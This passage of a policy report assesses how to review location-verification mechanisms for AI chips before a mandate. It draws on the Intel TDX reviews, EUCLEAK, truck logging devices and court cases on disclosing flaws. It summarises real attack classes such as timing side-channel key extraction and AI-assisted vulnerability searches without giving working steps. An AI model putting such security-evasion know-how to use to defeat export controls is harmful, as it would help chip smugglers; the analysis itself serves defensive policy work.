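The votes were lost because of how the election was handled, and years of work on the protocol could not have prevented that. A location check would also depend on equipment outside its protocol, as the election depended on the USB stick. This would include the equipment that loads device keys at the factory and the computer that holds the list of approved sites.

### Google's reviews of Intel TDX

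Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) build a trusted execution environment around a virtual machine, the software version of a computer that cloud companies rent to customers. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on TDX or AMD's equivalent in the server that houses the GPU. Google wanted to offer TDX to its cloud customers, so it would have suffered from any flaw it missed in review. It could also decide not to deploy the feature.

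In 2022, a Google team spent nine months reviewing the first version of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) before its release. Intel supplied design documents and the source code of the main components, and its engineers answered questions in regular meetings and through a shared list of issues. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes 81 possible lines of attack, which led to ten confirmed flaws and five further improvements.

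Intel rated the worst flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It would have let untrusted code run in a highly privileged mode and compromise any virtual machine that TDX was protecting. Intel fixed nine of the flaws in its code and addressed the tenth by changing its instructions to developers of server start-up firmware. It made all ten fixes before the final release (Google Project Zero, 2023).

Only two of the ten were memory errors, a common programming mistake that safer languages can largely prevent. Most were logic errors in a very complicated design, and reviewers can find those only if they understand what the design is supposed to do. Intel's documents and engineers probably helped a great deal with that.

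Google did not publish the cost of the review. If the five people named on the report had worked on it full-time for nine months, each at the specialist's rate of $240,000 a year used earlier, their time would have cost $900,000, or $90,000 for each flaw. This rough guess leaves out the time of Intel's engineers.

The review had large gaps, which Aktas and colleagues disclose. Intel did not provide the source code for MCHECK, which checks the machine's configuration as it starts. It also provided no test machines, so the team excluded attacks with malicious hardware. Nor did the team examine the part of the system that signs attestations for outsiders. In 2025, the TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors by physical means. Google's review was thorough about software but hardly covered physical attacks, which matter most when a smuggler owns the machine.

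Version 1.5 of TDX lets a cloud company move a protected virtual machine between servers while it is running. This and other new features added 34,862 lines of code. Intel and Microsoft reviewed the new version together, and the contents page of their report, published by Intel, lists six vulnerabilities. Google then examined version 1.5 in mid-2025, this time with a machine on which it could test attacks.

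*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five more vulnerabilities. The worst could have let a cloud operator take complete control of a customer's protected virtual machine. Unlike the flaws of 2022, these were in code that customers were already using. Intel had fixed all five by the time Google published, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

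These two reviews of one product allow a rough estimate of the share of flaws a good review catches. If the Microsoft review found six flaws and left five for Google, it caught 6 out of 11, or about 55%. The true share could be lower if both teams missed other flaws, or higher if Intel added some of the faulty code after Microsoft had finished. The estimate suggests that the earlier hypothetical example, in which a review catches serious flaws 60% of the time, was plausible.

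Google's second review also left out attacks that observe a protected program's pattern of memory use. In April 2026, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledged a paper by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, who said a malicious operator could infer private data from such observations. Intel replied that customers can prevent this by following its programming advice.

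### EUCLEAK and the limits of certification

The German company Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure elements, which are small chips that store a secret and sign messages with it. They are designed to protect the secret even from someone who can examine the chip in a laboratory. A device key in an AI chip would need the same protection.

Secure elements go through the most demanding form of certification, under an international scheme called Common Criteria. The maker states what the chip should withstand and pays a licensed laboratory to test it. A national authority then checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. At the highest levels, the laboratory must attack the chip as a skilled opponent would.

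In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the secret key could be recovered from Infineon chips anyway. Thomas Roche, of the French laboratory NinjaLab, found that one step in creating a signature took a slightly different amount of time depending on secret values. He recovered the key from a YubiKey, a small token used to log in to websites, by measuring its chip from outside as it signed. His equipment cost roughly €11,000. The flaw affected elliptic-curve signatures, which a location check might also use.

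NinjaLab says the flaw "went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 highest-level Common Criteria certification evaluations". If each evaluation had independently had even a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either the chance was far below 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. Lack of independence is probably at least part of the explanation. Evaluators commonly rely on earlier results when a new product reuses a certified component, so 80 evaluations of products that share the same code may provide little more assurance than a few.

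Roche was also lucky that another company's product had a similar Infineon chip and was open to programmers. He studied the chip's behaviour on that product because ordinary users cannot run their own programs on a YubiKey's chip. A reviewer should not have to depend on finding such a substitute.

In 2017, before EUCLEAK, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that another certified Infineon library had been generating weak keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

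After EUCLEAK, some products that Germany's federal security office had certified needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. But owners of older YubiKeys could not update them. Owners of an AI chip with a flaw in a fixed circuit would also be unable to fix it with an update.

Certification still has some value, because laboratories presumably make manufacturers fix many flaws before they get a certificate, and the public never hears about those. Roche's attack also required an expert to work on each token separately, which would hold back a smuggler with thousands of chips. But a government that required AI chips to have a Common Criteria certificate could not assume that the chips' device keys were safe.

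### Truck logging devices

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours, and since December 2017 federal rules have required most long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device that records those hours. The device connects to the truck's internal network, and many drivers would rather not have one.

Manufacturers check their own devices against the technical rules, certify that the devices comply, and register them on a federal list. The government doesn't test the devices before they go on sale. In July 2020, the FBI warned the industry that the rules contained no cybersecurity requirements for manufacturers.

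Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024), in *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*, found three critical vulnerabilities in commonly used electronic logging devices. They showed that someone could take over a device wirelessly and use it to send commands on the truck's network. They also warned of a worm, a malicious program that could spread from truck to truck. Colorado State University reported in *Researchers highlight potential cybersecurity threats to trucking industry, supply chain* (2024) that the findings apply broadly to more than 14 million medium and heavy trucks.

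The law had created much of this danger. FreightWaves' *‘Truck-to-truck worms’ introduced via ELDs could threaten major fleet disruption* quotes the paper's observation that a truck without the device has no wireless connection, and the device alone cannot command a truck. The law required owners to put the two together to record working hours. Opponents of chip mandates predict this kind of harm to lawful owners, although a location check would add less risk because most AI chips are already on a network.

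The European Union also requires trucks to record drivers' hours, and digital tachographs have been compulsory in new trucks since 2006. These devices need a security certificate from a formal evaluation, approval from a national authority and a test of whether they work with other makers' equipment, so the EU does not rely on the makers' own assurances. Although the rules were written to guard against cheating by drivers, some falsified their records by interfering with the sensor that reports the truck's movement. From 2012, the EU required new tachographs to check that sensor's data against a second source.

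To show how much the evaluation achieves, researchers would have to attack the American and European devices in the same way. But the American process clearly gave nobody outside the company the job of finding these flaws before trucks had to carry the devices. The regulator can remove a bad device from its list, but only after it learns of the problem.

### A bounty, a competition, seals and a firmware scheme

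The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a bug bounty on hardware in 2020. It had funded new processor designs meant to block common software attacks, and it let over 580 researchers attack prototypes over the internet for about three months. They spent more than 13,000 hours and found ten flaws, seven of them critical. The prototypes ran on reprogrammable chips in a cloud data centre, which gave hundreds of people access to expensive hardware. The same arrangement would work for the firmware of a location check, but remote testing can't show whether someone with the chip in hand could extract its key.

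Open competitions give reviewers much more time. In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to propose methods that would resist future quantum computers, and everyone could attack everyone else's entry. One entry, SIKE, survived for almost five years, and NIST moved it to the fourth round in July 2022. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that used a mathematical result from 1997 to recover a key in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

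NIST's competition served its purpose with SIKE because the scheme was broken before NIST had made it a standard, though the case is sometimes called a near-disaster. The break is also a strong reason not to put new cryptography into a mandated mechanism.

Seals more closely resemble the tamper-evident enclosures that some researchers propose for AI chips. Roger Johnston's team at the US national laboratories Los Alamos and later Argonne tested 244 kinds of seal, including some used for nuclear safeguards. One person could defeat the average seal in under two minutes with cheap tools. The team recorded the time and money that each attack required, which most reviews leave out. It also found that better inspection and inspector training could often expose the tampering at little cost.

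The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data centres, started a firmware review scheme in 2023 with support from Google and Microsoft. A manufacturer picks a reviewer from an approved list and gives it the source code. The reviewer publishes a short signed report that identifies the exact version examined and lists any remaining flaws, which saves cloud companies from each repeating the audit. The scheme would suit firmware for a location check, although the manufacturer still chooses and pays the reviewer.

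### What AI models change

Google's second TDX review also produced some useful figures on AI-assisted flaw finding. Swidowski and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models to look for a type of weakness in which a processor, working ahead to save time, briefly touches memory it should not. They went about it as follows:

1. The code and its documentation were too long for the model to read at once, so the team's scripts divided them into 97 parts, one for each function that outside software could call on.
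2. Gemini spent about three minutes on each part, or roughly five hours in all, and produced about 200 reports.
3. The reviewers spent about three days sorting the reports. Almost half were duplicates, and many others described things that were harmless or very hard to exploit.
4. Sixteen cases remained. Intel had already protected nine of them, and two could not be exploited on its hardware. The other five were new, and Intel accepted that they affected security.

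If one specialist did the sorting, at about $1,000 a day, the labour cost about $3,000, or $600 for each new finding. That is far less than the $90,000 per flaw estimated for the first review, but the figures aren't really comparable, because the search covered one narrow type of weakness and the specialists already knew the code well.

The models were less helpful with memory errors and mistakes of logic. Their reports often looked right but contained mistakes that a human reviewer might also make, so checking them took a long time. The team got better results when a fresh session of the model checked each report, because a session that had reported a flaw tended not to change its conclusion. Much of this work used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI models have improved greatly since, so these figures probably understate what a review could achieve at the end of 2026.

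Cheaper searches also help smugglers. In the earlier example, a ring that spent $5 million to find a way around a check needed about 610 chips to make a profit. If AI models cut the cost of the search to $500,000, the ring would need only about 61. Deploying a mechanism before reviewers have searched it for flaws therefore becomes riskier each year. Reviewers can keep an advantage if they search first, have the source code, and repeat the search whenever the code changes. Repeating a search costs little when it takes a few days.

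AI models do not remove the work that has to be done by hand on each chip. The results also concern only firmware, so they don't show how well a model would find flaws in a circuit or a tamper sensor.

### Why some reviews worked

| Review | Who arranged it | What the reviewers could examine | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sVote's source code, 2019 | The researchers themselves | Source code and specification | Weeks | Fundamental flaws, one of them also in the certified version |
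| New Swiss system | Federal Chancellery, plus Swiss Post's bounty | Code, infrastructure and operation | About two years before use, then continuing | Many gaps before use; no critical flaw reported in public tests since |
| TDX 1.0 | Google, a future customer, with Intel | Most of the source code, no test machine | Nine months | Ten flaws, all fixed before release |
| TDX 1.5 | Google, with Intel | Most of the source code and a test machine | Up to six months | Five flaws in code already in use |
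| Infineon chips | The maker, through licensed laboratories | The chips and their design | About 80 evaluations in 14 years | Missed EUCLEAK |
| US truck devices | Each maker | Its own product | No set period | Academics later found three critical flaws |
| DARPA's prototypes | DARPA | Processors, through the internet | About three months | Ten flaws before any product |
| SIKE | NIST, with volunteers | The complete mathematical design | Almost five years | Fatal flaw before standardisation |

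Reviewers' access seems to have made the most difference to whether they found serious flaws. In the best comparison, from Switzerland in 2019, two groups examined the same product in the same weeks. Thousands of people attacked it from outside and found nothing serious, while a few who read the code found that its central guarantee did not hold. For an AI chip, full access would mean the firmware's source code, the design of the key store and enough chips for destructive testing.

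Many of the flaws that surfaced later were outside the scope of the original review. Google excluded physical attacks and signed attestations from its first review, and other researchers found a serious weakness in those areas. The Clipper panel published its findings on the cipher, but the problem was in the key escrow. Readers of a favourable report on a location check would need to know what the reviewers had not examined, particularly if that included attacks by the chip's owner.

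The evidence on independence is less clear. Google does business with Intel, and DARPA was testing designs it had paid for, yet both published serious flaws. Both had a reason to want the flaws found, since missed flaws would have exposed Google's customers and DARPA wanted processors that worked. A laboratory that certifies a chip for its maker has less to lose from a flaw that nobody finds for 14 years. For a location check, the government has the strongest interest in a rigorous test.

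The length of a review mattered less than might be expected. Researchers broke sVote in weeks, while 14 years of evaluations missed EUCLEAK. Breaking SIKE did take years, because the attack depended on a mathematical idea that nobody had thought to apply. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows a year before location checks become compulsory. A review as long as Google's nine-month review of TDX would fit within that year if it began almost at once.

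Reviewing a mechanism achieves little if nobody has to act on the flaws found. Intel could still change TDX in 2022, and Google did not have to offer it. Swiss Post withdrew sVote when the results became public. The companies behind HDCP knew about its central flaw in 2001 but used the protocol anyway.

Most of these cases are well known because someone found a flaw, which limits what we can infer from them. Researchers choose targets that they expect to break. A company whose red team finds no serious flaws rarely publishes the report, and a laboratory doesn't announce the weaknesses that a manufacturer fixed before certification. The published record therefore probably makes certification look worse than it is, and it can't be used to estimate how many mechanisms are sound. The Swiss tests are a partial exception because they take place every year and Swiss Post reports the results even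 when they are unremarkable. Swidowski and colleagues also describe attacks that failed, including one that would have taken about 2,285 years.

The comparison is more useful for showing which kind of review catches a flaw than for estimating *p*. If half of all proposed mechanisms had a serious flaw and reviewers caught half of those in time, *p* would be 25%. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to justify a six-month delay for a long-lived hardware flaw, but the delay would only break even for a flaw that would stay open for two years. The share of mechanisms with a serious flaw is a guess, and the share caught in time is based mainly on two reviews of one Intel product.

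## Should the design and its flaws be made public?

Reviewers who could read a product's code or design found many of the most serious flaws. The simplest way to give reviewers that access is to publish everything, but smugglers could then read it too. A government that mandates a mechanism has to decide how much of the design to reveal and what should happen when somebody finds a flaw.

### The case for each side

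In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle more broadly: a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. The key is the exception because an army can change it overnight, much faster than it can redesign and replace its cipher machines.

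This reasoning fits AI chips imperfectly, because Nvidia burns the device key into fuses and nobody can change it after a leak. Relying on secret keys is still better than relying on a secret design, because a leaked device key exposes one chip, while a flaw hidden in a secret design may expose every chip that uses it.

Openness also lets more people look for flaws before smugglers find them. Wallach (2001), a computer scientist at Rice University, told a US court that systems without public scrutiny "are almost always poor systems that are easily broken". TEA1, a radio cipher kept secret for decades, fits that description, although the public rarely hears about secret systems that nobody has broken.

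Foreign buyers also have a reason to want the design published. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, Nvidia could deny the charge but had no published design to support its denial. A published design would at least let buyers check for an off-switch in the design. They would still need evidence that the chip matches the design, which is much harder to provide for silicon than for software.

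The case for secrecy is strongest for hardware. A software company can often fix a published flaw within weeks, but redesigning a chip may take two to three years, and smugglers can read about the flaw the day it is published. Laboratories that certify smart cards partly accept this argument, because they rate an attack as harder if it requires confidential knowledge of the design.

Secrecy mainly raises *F*, the one-time cost of finding a way around a check, rather than *c*, the cost per chip. If a secret design added $1 million to the $5 million search in the earlier example, the smuggling ring would break even at about 730 chips instead of 610. That would hardly matter to a ring that moves 10,000. The benefit also disappears once anyone leaks the design. Secrecy can help against small smugglers, but a government should not count on it against large ones.

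### Specification, source code, report and flaw

A government can publish some of this information and withhold the rest. The specification describes the messages, the signature method and the rules for accepting a reply. Publishing it does little harm, since a sound protocol doesn't depend on keeping these details secret. It also lets outsiders find basic mistakes, as they did with HDCP.

Whether to publish source code is a harder choice because the code helps both reviewers and attackers much more. Switzerland publishes the code of its voting system, and AI models now make it easy to search such code for flaws, which would also help a smuggler. Publication is safer if the manufacturer first lets reviewers search the code and repairs the flaws they find, although some will remain. The code may not stay secret for long anyway. In 2022, thieves took source code for Nvidia's drivers and firmware.

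The review report can be public even if the code is not. Buyers and legislators need to know what the reviewers did and did not examine, and how many chips and how much money each successful attack required. They don't need working instructions for an attack. Google's reports on Intel's TDX, for example, gave technical detail about flaws that Intel had already fixed.

An unfixed flaw is the most dangerous thing to publish, so researchers usually delay. They have commonly given makers about six weeks for software and six months for hardware. They set the publication date when they report the flaw, so the maker can't postpone publication by doing nothing. Makers have often objected to this fixed date, and some have gone to court or threatened to.

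### The music industry's public challenge

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of about 180 music, electronics and software companies, invited the public to attack six technologies it was considering for copy protection. Four were watermarks, faint sounds hidden in a recording for a music player to detect. A watermark had to be inaudible to listeners and impossible to remove without spoiling the music.

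The challenge lasted just over three weeks. According to *Declaration of Edward Felten* (Felten, 2001), participants received music clips and could submit altered versions to an automated test, which checked whether the watermark was gone and the sound was still good. Successful attackers could share in a $10,000 prize if they signed an agreement to keep the details secret, but those who gave up the prize did not have to sign. Felten's team, from Princeton, Rice and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave up the money so that it could publish.

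*Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) reports that the team removed all four watermarks to the satisfaction of the automated judge, with neither documentation nor direct access to the software that added and detected them. According to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*, SDMI argued that the team's methods had damaged the sound, but later announced that two attacks had succeeded, without saying whose. Felten had offered to repeat the attacks on other music under the same conditions, but SDMI had declined.

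A workshop accepted the team's paper for presentation in April 2001. Felten sent an advance copy to Verance, the company behind one of the watermarks, and Verance asked for 25 changes. He said the changes would have removed nearly all the technical detail, and that Verance never claimed anything in the paper was untrue.

On 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) warned that publication could expose the team to action under the DMCA, the US law against breaking copy protection. He argued that the challenge's terms allowed the team to attack the clips but not to disclose what it learned from the attacks. He sent copies to Felten's university and to the workshop's organiser.

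Oppenheim had a stronger argument about Verance's watermark than about the others. Companies were already using it on DVD-Audio discs, so the paper would expose a flaw in a product on sale. If a technology was not yet in use, SDMI could choose a different one, which was the stated purpose of the challenge.

The organisers removed the paper and then reinstated it, but the authors withdrew it because they thought the legal risk was too great. The results became public despite the threat, because somebody had put an early draft online on 20 April. Within hours of the withdrawal, Oppenheim said that SDMI had never intended to sue. In May, SDMI announced that its members could not agree on any of the technologies.

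In June, the researchers and USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, sued for a ruling that they could publish. The defendants then promised not to sue over the paper, and Scott Craver presented it at a USENIX conference on 15 August. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory because he expected further attempts to suppress research.

The judge dismissed the researchers' lawsuit in November. The parties they feared would sue them had promised not to, so the judge found no "actual case or controversy," according to a transcript published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2001), the digital-rights group that represented the researchers. The government had told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls, according to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002). The researchers decided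 not to appeal, but Felten said he would have preferred a ruling he could enforce.

Nobody sued the researchers, but Felten told the court that he had spent much more time defending his right to publish than doing the research and writing the paper. An invitation to attack a location check would therefore need to state in advance what the reviewers may publish and when, in terms that bind the chip's maker and its suppliers.

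### Two courts, two answers

Courts have ruled on whether researchers may publish flaws in chips already in use. Building passes and transport cards, including London's Oyster card and the new Dutch travel card, used the MIFARE Classic, a chip made by the Dutch company NXP that relied on a secret cipher. In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen announced that they had broken the chip's security, and they planned to publish the details in October.

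NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop university researchers from publishing their paper on its Mifare chip. It argued that criminals would use the paper to get past security systems and travel free, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. An NXP director said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and needed more time for extra security measures (DutchNews, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008). Computable reported before the hearing that the university had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP had refused.

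On 18 July, the court ruled for the university. It treated scientific publication as protected by the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and weighed that right against NXP's interests. The judge held that any damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings" (quoted in Silicon Semiconductor), not from the article. This reasoning is persuasive for NXP's losses, but less so for those of a building owner who did not choose the cipher and might need months to replace every card.

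Five years later, an English judge ruled the opposite way in a case about Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys. A car with this system will start only if the key's chip answers an electronic challenge correctly. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud found weaknesses in the secret algorithm that produces the answer. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013 and went to court alongside Thales, the French defence company that had developed the algorithm.

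In June, Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction against publishing the algorithm, as York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* recounts. One reason was that the researchers had obtained it by analysing a commercial program for programming car keys. The judge thought the program's makers had probably acquired the algorithm improperly and the researchers should have realised this. Taking apart the chip would have been a legitimate way to recover the algorithm, at a cost of about €50,000. The judge was also concerned that publication would make car theft easier, Bitdefender (2015) notes. He called the researchers' talk of responsible disclosure a "mantra" and thought responsible academics would have agreed to wait longer.

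The paper appeared in August 2015, two years late, after the researchers agreed to remove one sentence. By then, according to SOLV (2015), they understood that measures had been taken against some of the attacks. The delay may therefore have protected some cars, but it also left other owners without details of a weakness in cars they were still driving.

The two rulings are less contradictory than they look, because the English case depended heavily on the doubtful source of the algorithm and was decided before a full trial. But they leave the legal position of AI chip reviewers uncertain. A laboratory that buys and examines a chip is in a stronger position than one that works from leaked code, even if both find the same flaw. The researchers who broke the Swiss voting system in 2019 used copies circulating online, and a court that followed the English reasoning might have looked unfavourably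 on them.

### What researchers may do now

American researchers have more legal protection now than Felten had in 2001. In 2015, the Librarian of Congress added a temporary exemption to the DMCA for security research, later widened it, and renewed it in October 2024 for another three years. It lets researchers bypass protections on software in any device they have lawfully acquired, if they act in good faith and take care to avoid harm. They no longer have to ask the maker's permission first, a requirement in the DMCA's original exceptions.

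The exemption does not cover distributing a tool that defeats the protection, so a paper that included a working program would be riskier than one that only described the flaw. The exemption also does not override a contract, so a manufacturer that lends chips to a reviewer can still insist on confidentiality.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer-crime law. The policy helps a researcher who tests a location server more than one who takes apart a purchased chip, since the law mainly concerns access to other people's computers. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

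Legal fears still affect research. For the 2026 study *Above the Parapets*, Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas asked 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about their experiences of legal risk. The participants discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Park and Thomas chose people who had faced such risks, so the study can explain how legal threats affect research but not how common they are.

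#### Export controls

US export law doesn't generally prevent a researcher from publishing a flaw in a controlled chip. However, it treats giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the same American laboratory. The controls on advanced AI chips cover information needed to develop or produce them, but not information available to the public without restriction, including conference papers. They also exclude drafts that researchers send to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing. University research intended for publication is usually outside the controls too, unless the researchers have accepted limits on publishing it.

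A researcher could therefore present a flaw without a licence at a conference attended by Chinese engineers, but might need one to send a Chinese colleague the manufacturer's confidential circuit diagrams. A description of why a location check fails may not be controlled, because it doesn't explain how to make the chip. Separate rules on software for breaking into computers also exempt reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw. Shipping the chip itself to a foreign laboratory may require a licence, depending on the country.

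Confidential reviews face more export restrictions than open ones. Classifying the design would also limit the review to people with security clearances. That would probably exclude Thomas Roche, who found EUCLEAK, and the Dutch team that broke TEA1.

#### Europe and China

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in connected products sold in the EU, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) says companies mostly shared such information voluntarily before then. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team,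 not directly to the public. The European Commission says the national team may delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries in exceptional circumstances.

The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the permission of the system's owner. This leaves a gap in the reporting duty for mandated mechanisms, because the attacker may be the owner. If a smuggler defeats the location check on a chip he owns, the manufacturer would apparently not have to report the flaw as actively exploited. The duty also would not cover a flaw that a reviewer had found but nobody had used.

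China's rules give the state early knowledge of flaws. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the provider has a fix, and may not share an undisclosed one with foreign organisations or individuals other than the provider. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months after the company did not promptly tell it about a major flaw that one of the division's engineers had reported to the American foundation responsible for the software.

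A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in Nvidia's location check could therefore tell Nvidia and the Chinese government, but not the US Commerce Department. A chipmaker that sold the affected chip in China might also have to report it there within two days. The Chinese government, whose access to chips the mechanism is meant to limit, might still learn of a flaw that was kept out of American conferences.

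### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Processor makers have already kept a serious hardware flaw secret while they prepared repairs. Spectre and Meltdown exploited the way modern processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, which could let one program learn another's secrets. They affected many Intel chips, and Spectre also affected chips from AMD and Arm. The disclosure went like this:

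1. Google researchers privately reported the first problems to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers later found some of the same flaws independently.
2. The chipmakers brought in the companies that write operating systems and run large clouds, because much of the repair had to be in their software.
3. Google normally published after 90 days, but it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 because the repairs were unusually complicated.
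4. Programmers began adding protections to Linux, whose code is public. Outsiders noticed the unusual changes and started to guess the reason.
5. Press reports appeared on 2 January, and the companies and researchers published the next day.

The embargo had lasted 216 days and ended six days early. It gave the largest companies time to protect most of their customers, but many smaller cloud companies and the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned the government because it had no sign that anyone was using the flaws. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some customers before the flaws became public, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Under China's 2021 rules, a Chinese company told about such a flaw in its own products would now have two days to inform the ministry.

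The repairs were also imperfect. In late January, Intel asked customers to stop installing some of its updates because they were making computers restart unexpectedly. Software could block Meltdown and reduce the danger from Spectre, but better protection required new processors.

An embargo on a flaw in an AI chip could involve fewer companies, since Nvidia controls both the chip and much of its software. Seven months might be enough to write and test new firmware, but it would not be enough to redesign a key store. A new chip takes two or three years, and a group of companies is unlikely to keep a flaw secret for that long. The length of an embargo therefore has to depend on what the maker can do during it.

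### A flaw that nobody can fix

Suppose that, a year after location checks become compulsory, a researcher finds a cheap way to extract the device key from every chip of one generation, and no update can prevent it. The regulator would have a legitimate reason to want the method kept secret, because publishing it would reduce *F* to almost nothing for every smuggler, and lawful owners would have no fix to install.

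Keeping a flaw secret helps less if smugglers are likely to find it anyway. In 2017, RAND researchers estimated from one collection of secret software flaws that outsiders discover about 5.7% a year. A Harvard study the same year found that more than one party independently discovered 15–20% of the flaws in its data within a year. If these rates held for five years, the chance of rediscovery would be about 25% at 5.7% a year and about 67% at 20% a year. Hardware may be harder to study than software, but smugglers have an unusually strong motive to find flaws, and one who succeeded would be unlikely to announce it.

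The regulator also has less defensible reasons to keep a flaw secret. Disclosing it would show that officials had required a mechanism that did not work, and might lead Congress to drop the requirement. NIST publicly defended the known weakness in Clipper only after Matt Blaze had exposed it. While the flaw stays secret, Commerce might keep approving exports because it trusts the location checks or wants to appear to. Smugglers could then get more chips, even though the secrecy was meant to hinder them.

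Disclosing that a check has failed is less dangerous than disclosing how to defeat it. If Commerce announced only that it no longer accepted pings from one generation of chips, smugglers would learn that a flaw existed and was worth looking for, but they would still have to find it. Congress could then reconsider the mandate, and officials could send inspectors instead. A sudden increase in inspections of a single type of chip would probably reveal the failure even without an announcement.

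Commerce also probably couldn't stop an independent researcher from publishing, because American courts very rarely block publication in advance. Commerce would have much more control over reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements or received classified information. A regulator that expects bad news therefore has a reason to hire reviewers on those terms, which would take away the freedom to publish that makes a review independent.

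For a ping, it is probably best to announce the failure promptly but withhold the method for a fixed period that the regulator can't extend by itself. Usage licensing leaves less room for delay. If a flaw let an intruder stop lawful owners' chips, a hospital or cloud company would need to know at once to arrange backup computing, even though the warning would also reach smugglers.

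## What a review process before a mandate would contain

A regulator is less able to hide unfavourable findings if it has to set the rules of a review before anyone knows the result. Several organisations, including CNAS and CSET, have proposed parts of such a review for AI chips. The other steps are inferences from what went right or wrong in earlier cases.

| Step | Case that supports it | Origin |
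|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the goal and threat model | Clipper's panel considered eavesdroppers, but not callers who wanted to disable the escrow | Partly published (CNAS, O'Gara and colleagues) |
| 2. Publish the specification | Outsiders found HDCP's central flaw from its specification | Published (Abelson and colleagues) |
| 3. Appoint reviewers whom neither the maker nor the regulator can dismiss | One of Clipper's reviewers worked for the company selling the phone | Inferred |
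| 4. Give them devices, documents and legal protection | Felten's team withdrew its paper after a legal threat | Inferred |
| 5. Test the whole system, including servers, key handling and people | Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 votes because of a USB stick | Inferred; Swiss law requires it for online voting |
| 6. Run a red team, then an open bounty | In 2019, readers of the Swiss code found what thousands of outside attackers missed | Published (CNAS) |
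| 7. Require a written answer to every finding | Companies used HDCP for years after researchers had exposed its flaw | Inferred |
| 8. Publish a report, with a time-limited confidential annex | Google published its TDX findings once Intel had fixed the flaws | Inferred |
| 9. Decide | The record industry dropped its copying control after it failed a government test | Partly published (CSET) |
| 10. Pilot | Nvidia's own driver release undid its mining limit within three weeks | Partly published (CNAS, CSET) |
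| 11. Repeat the test when the design changes | Google found five new flaws in the next version of TDX | Inferred |

### Setting the terms

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, already states most of the goal. The check must show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern" (a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names). The text doesn't specify which smugglers the check must withstand. It mentions threat models only as a possible research topic for the study due after two years, but reviewers would need a threat model at the start.

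A threat model for a ping might describe three opponents: a small reseller with a few hundred chips and no laboratory, a smuggling ring with thousands of chips and several million dollars to spend, and a state laboratory that can take apart almost any chip. AI Frontiers mentions a real deal of the ring's size, in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Commerce could reasonably require a ping to withstand the reseller and the ring, and admit in advance that a state laboratory will sometimes defeat it.

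Attackers' abilities will also change while the chips are in use. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that on 2 December 2026, the NSA and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Reviewers should therefore check that the maker can change the signature method for pings through a firmware update.

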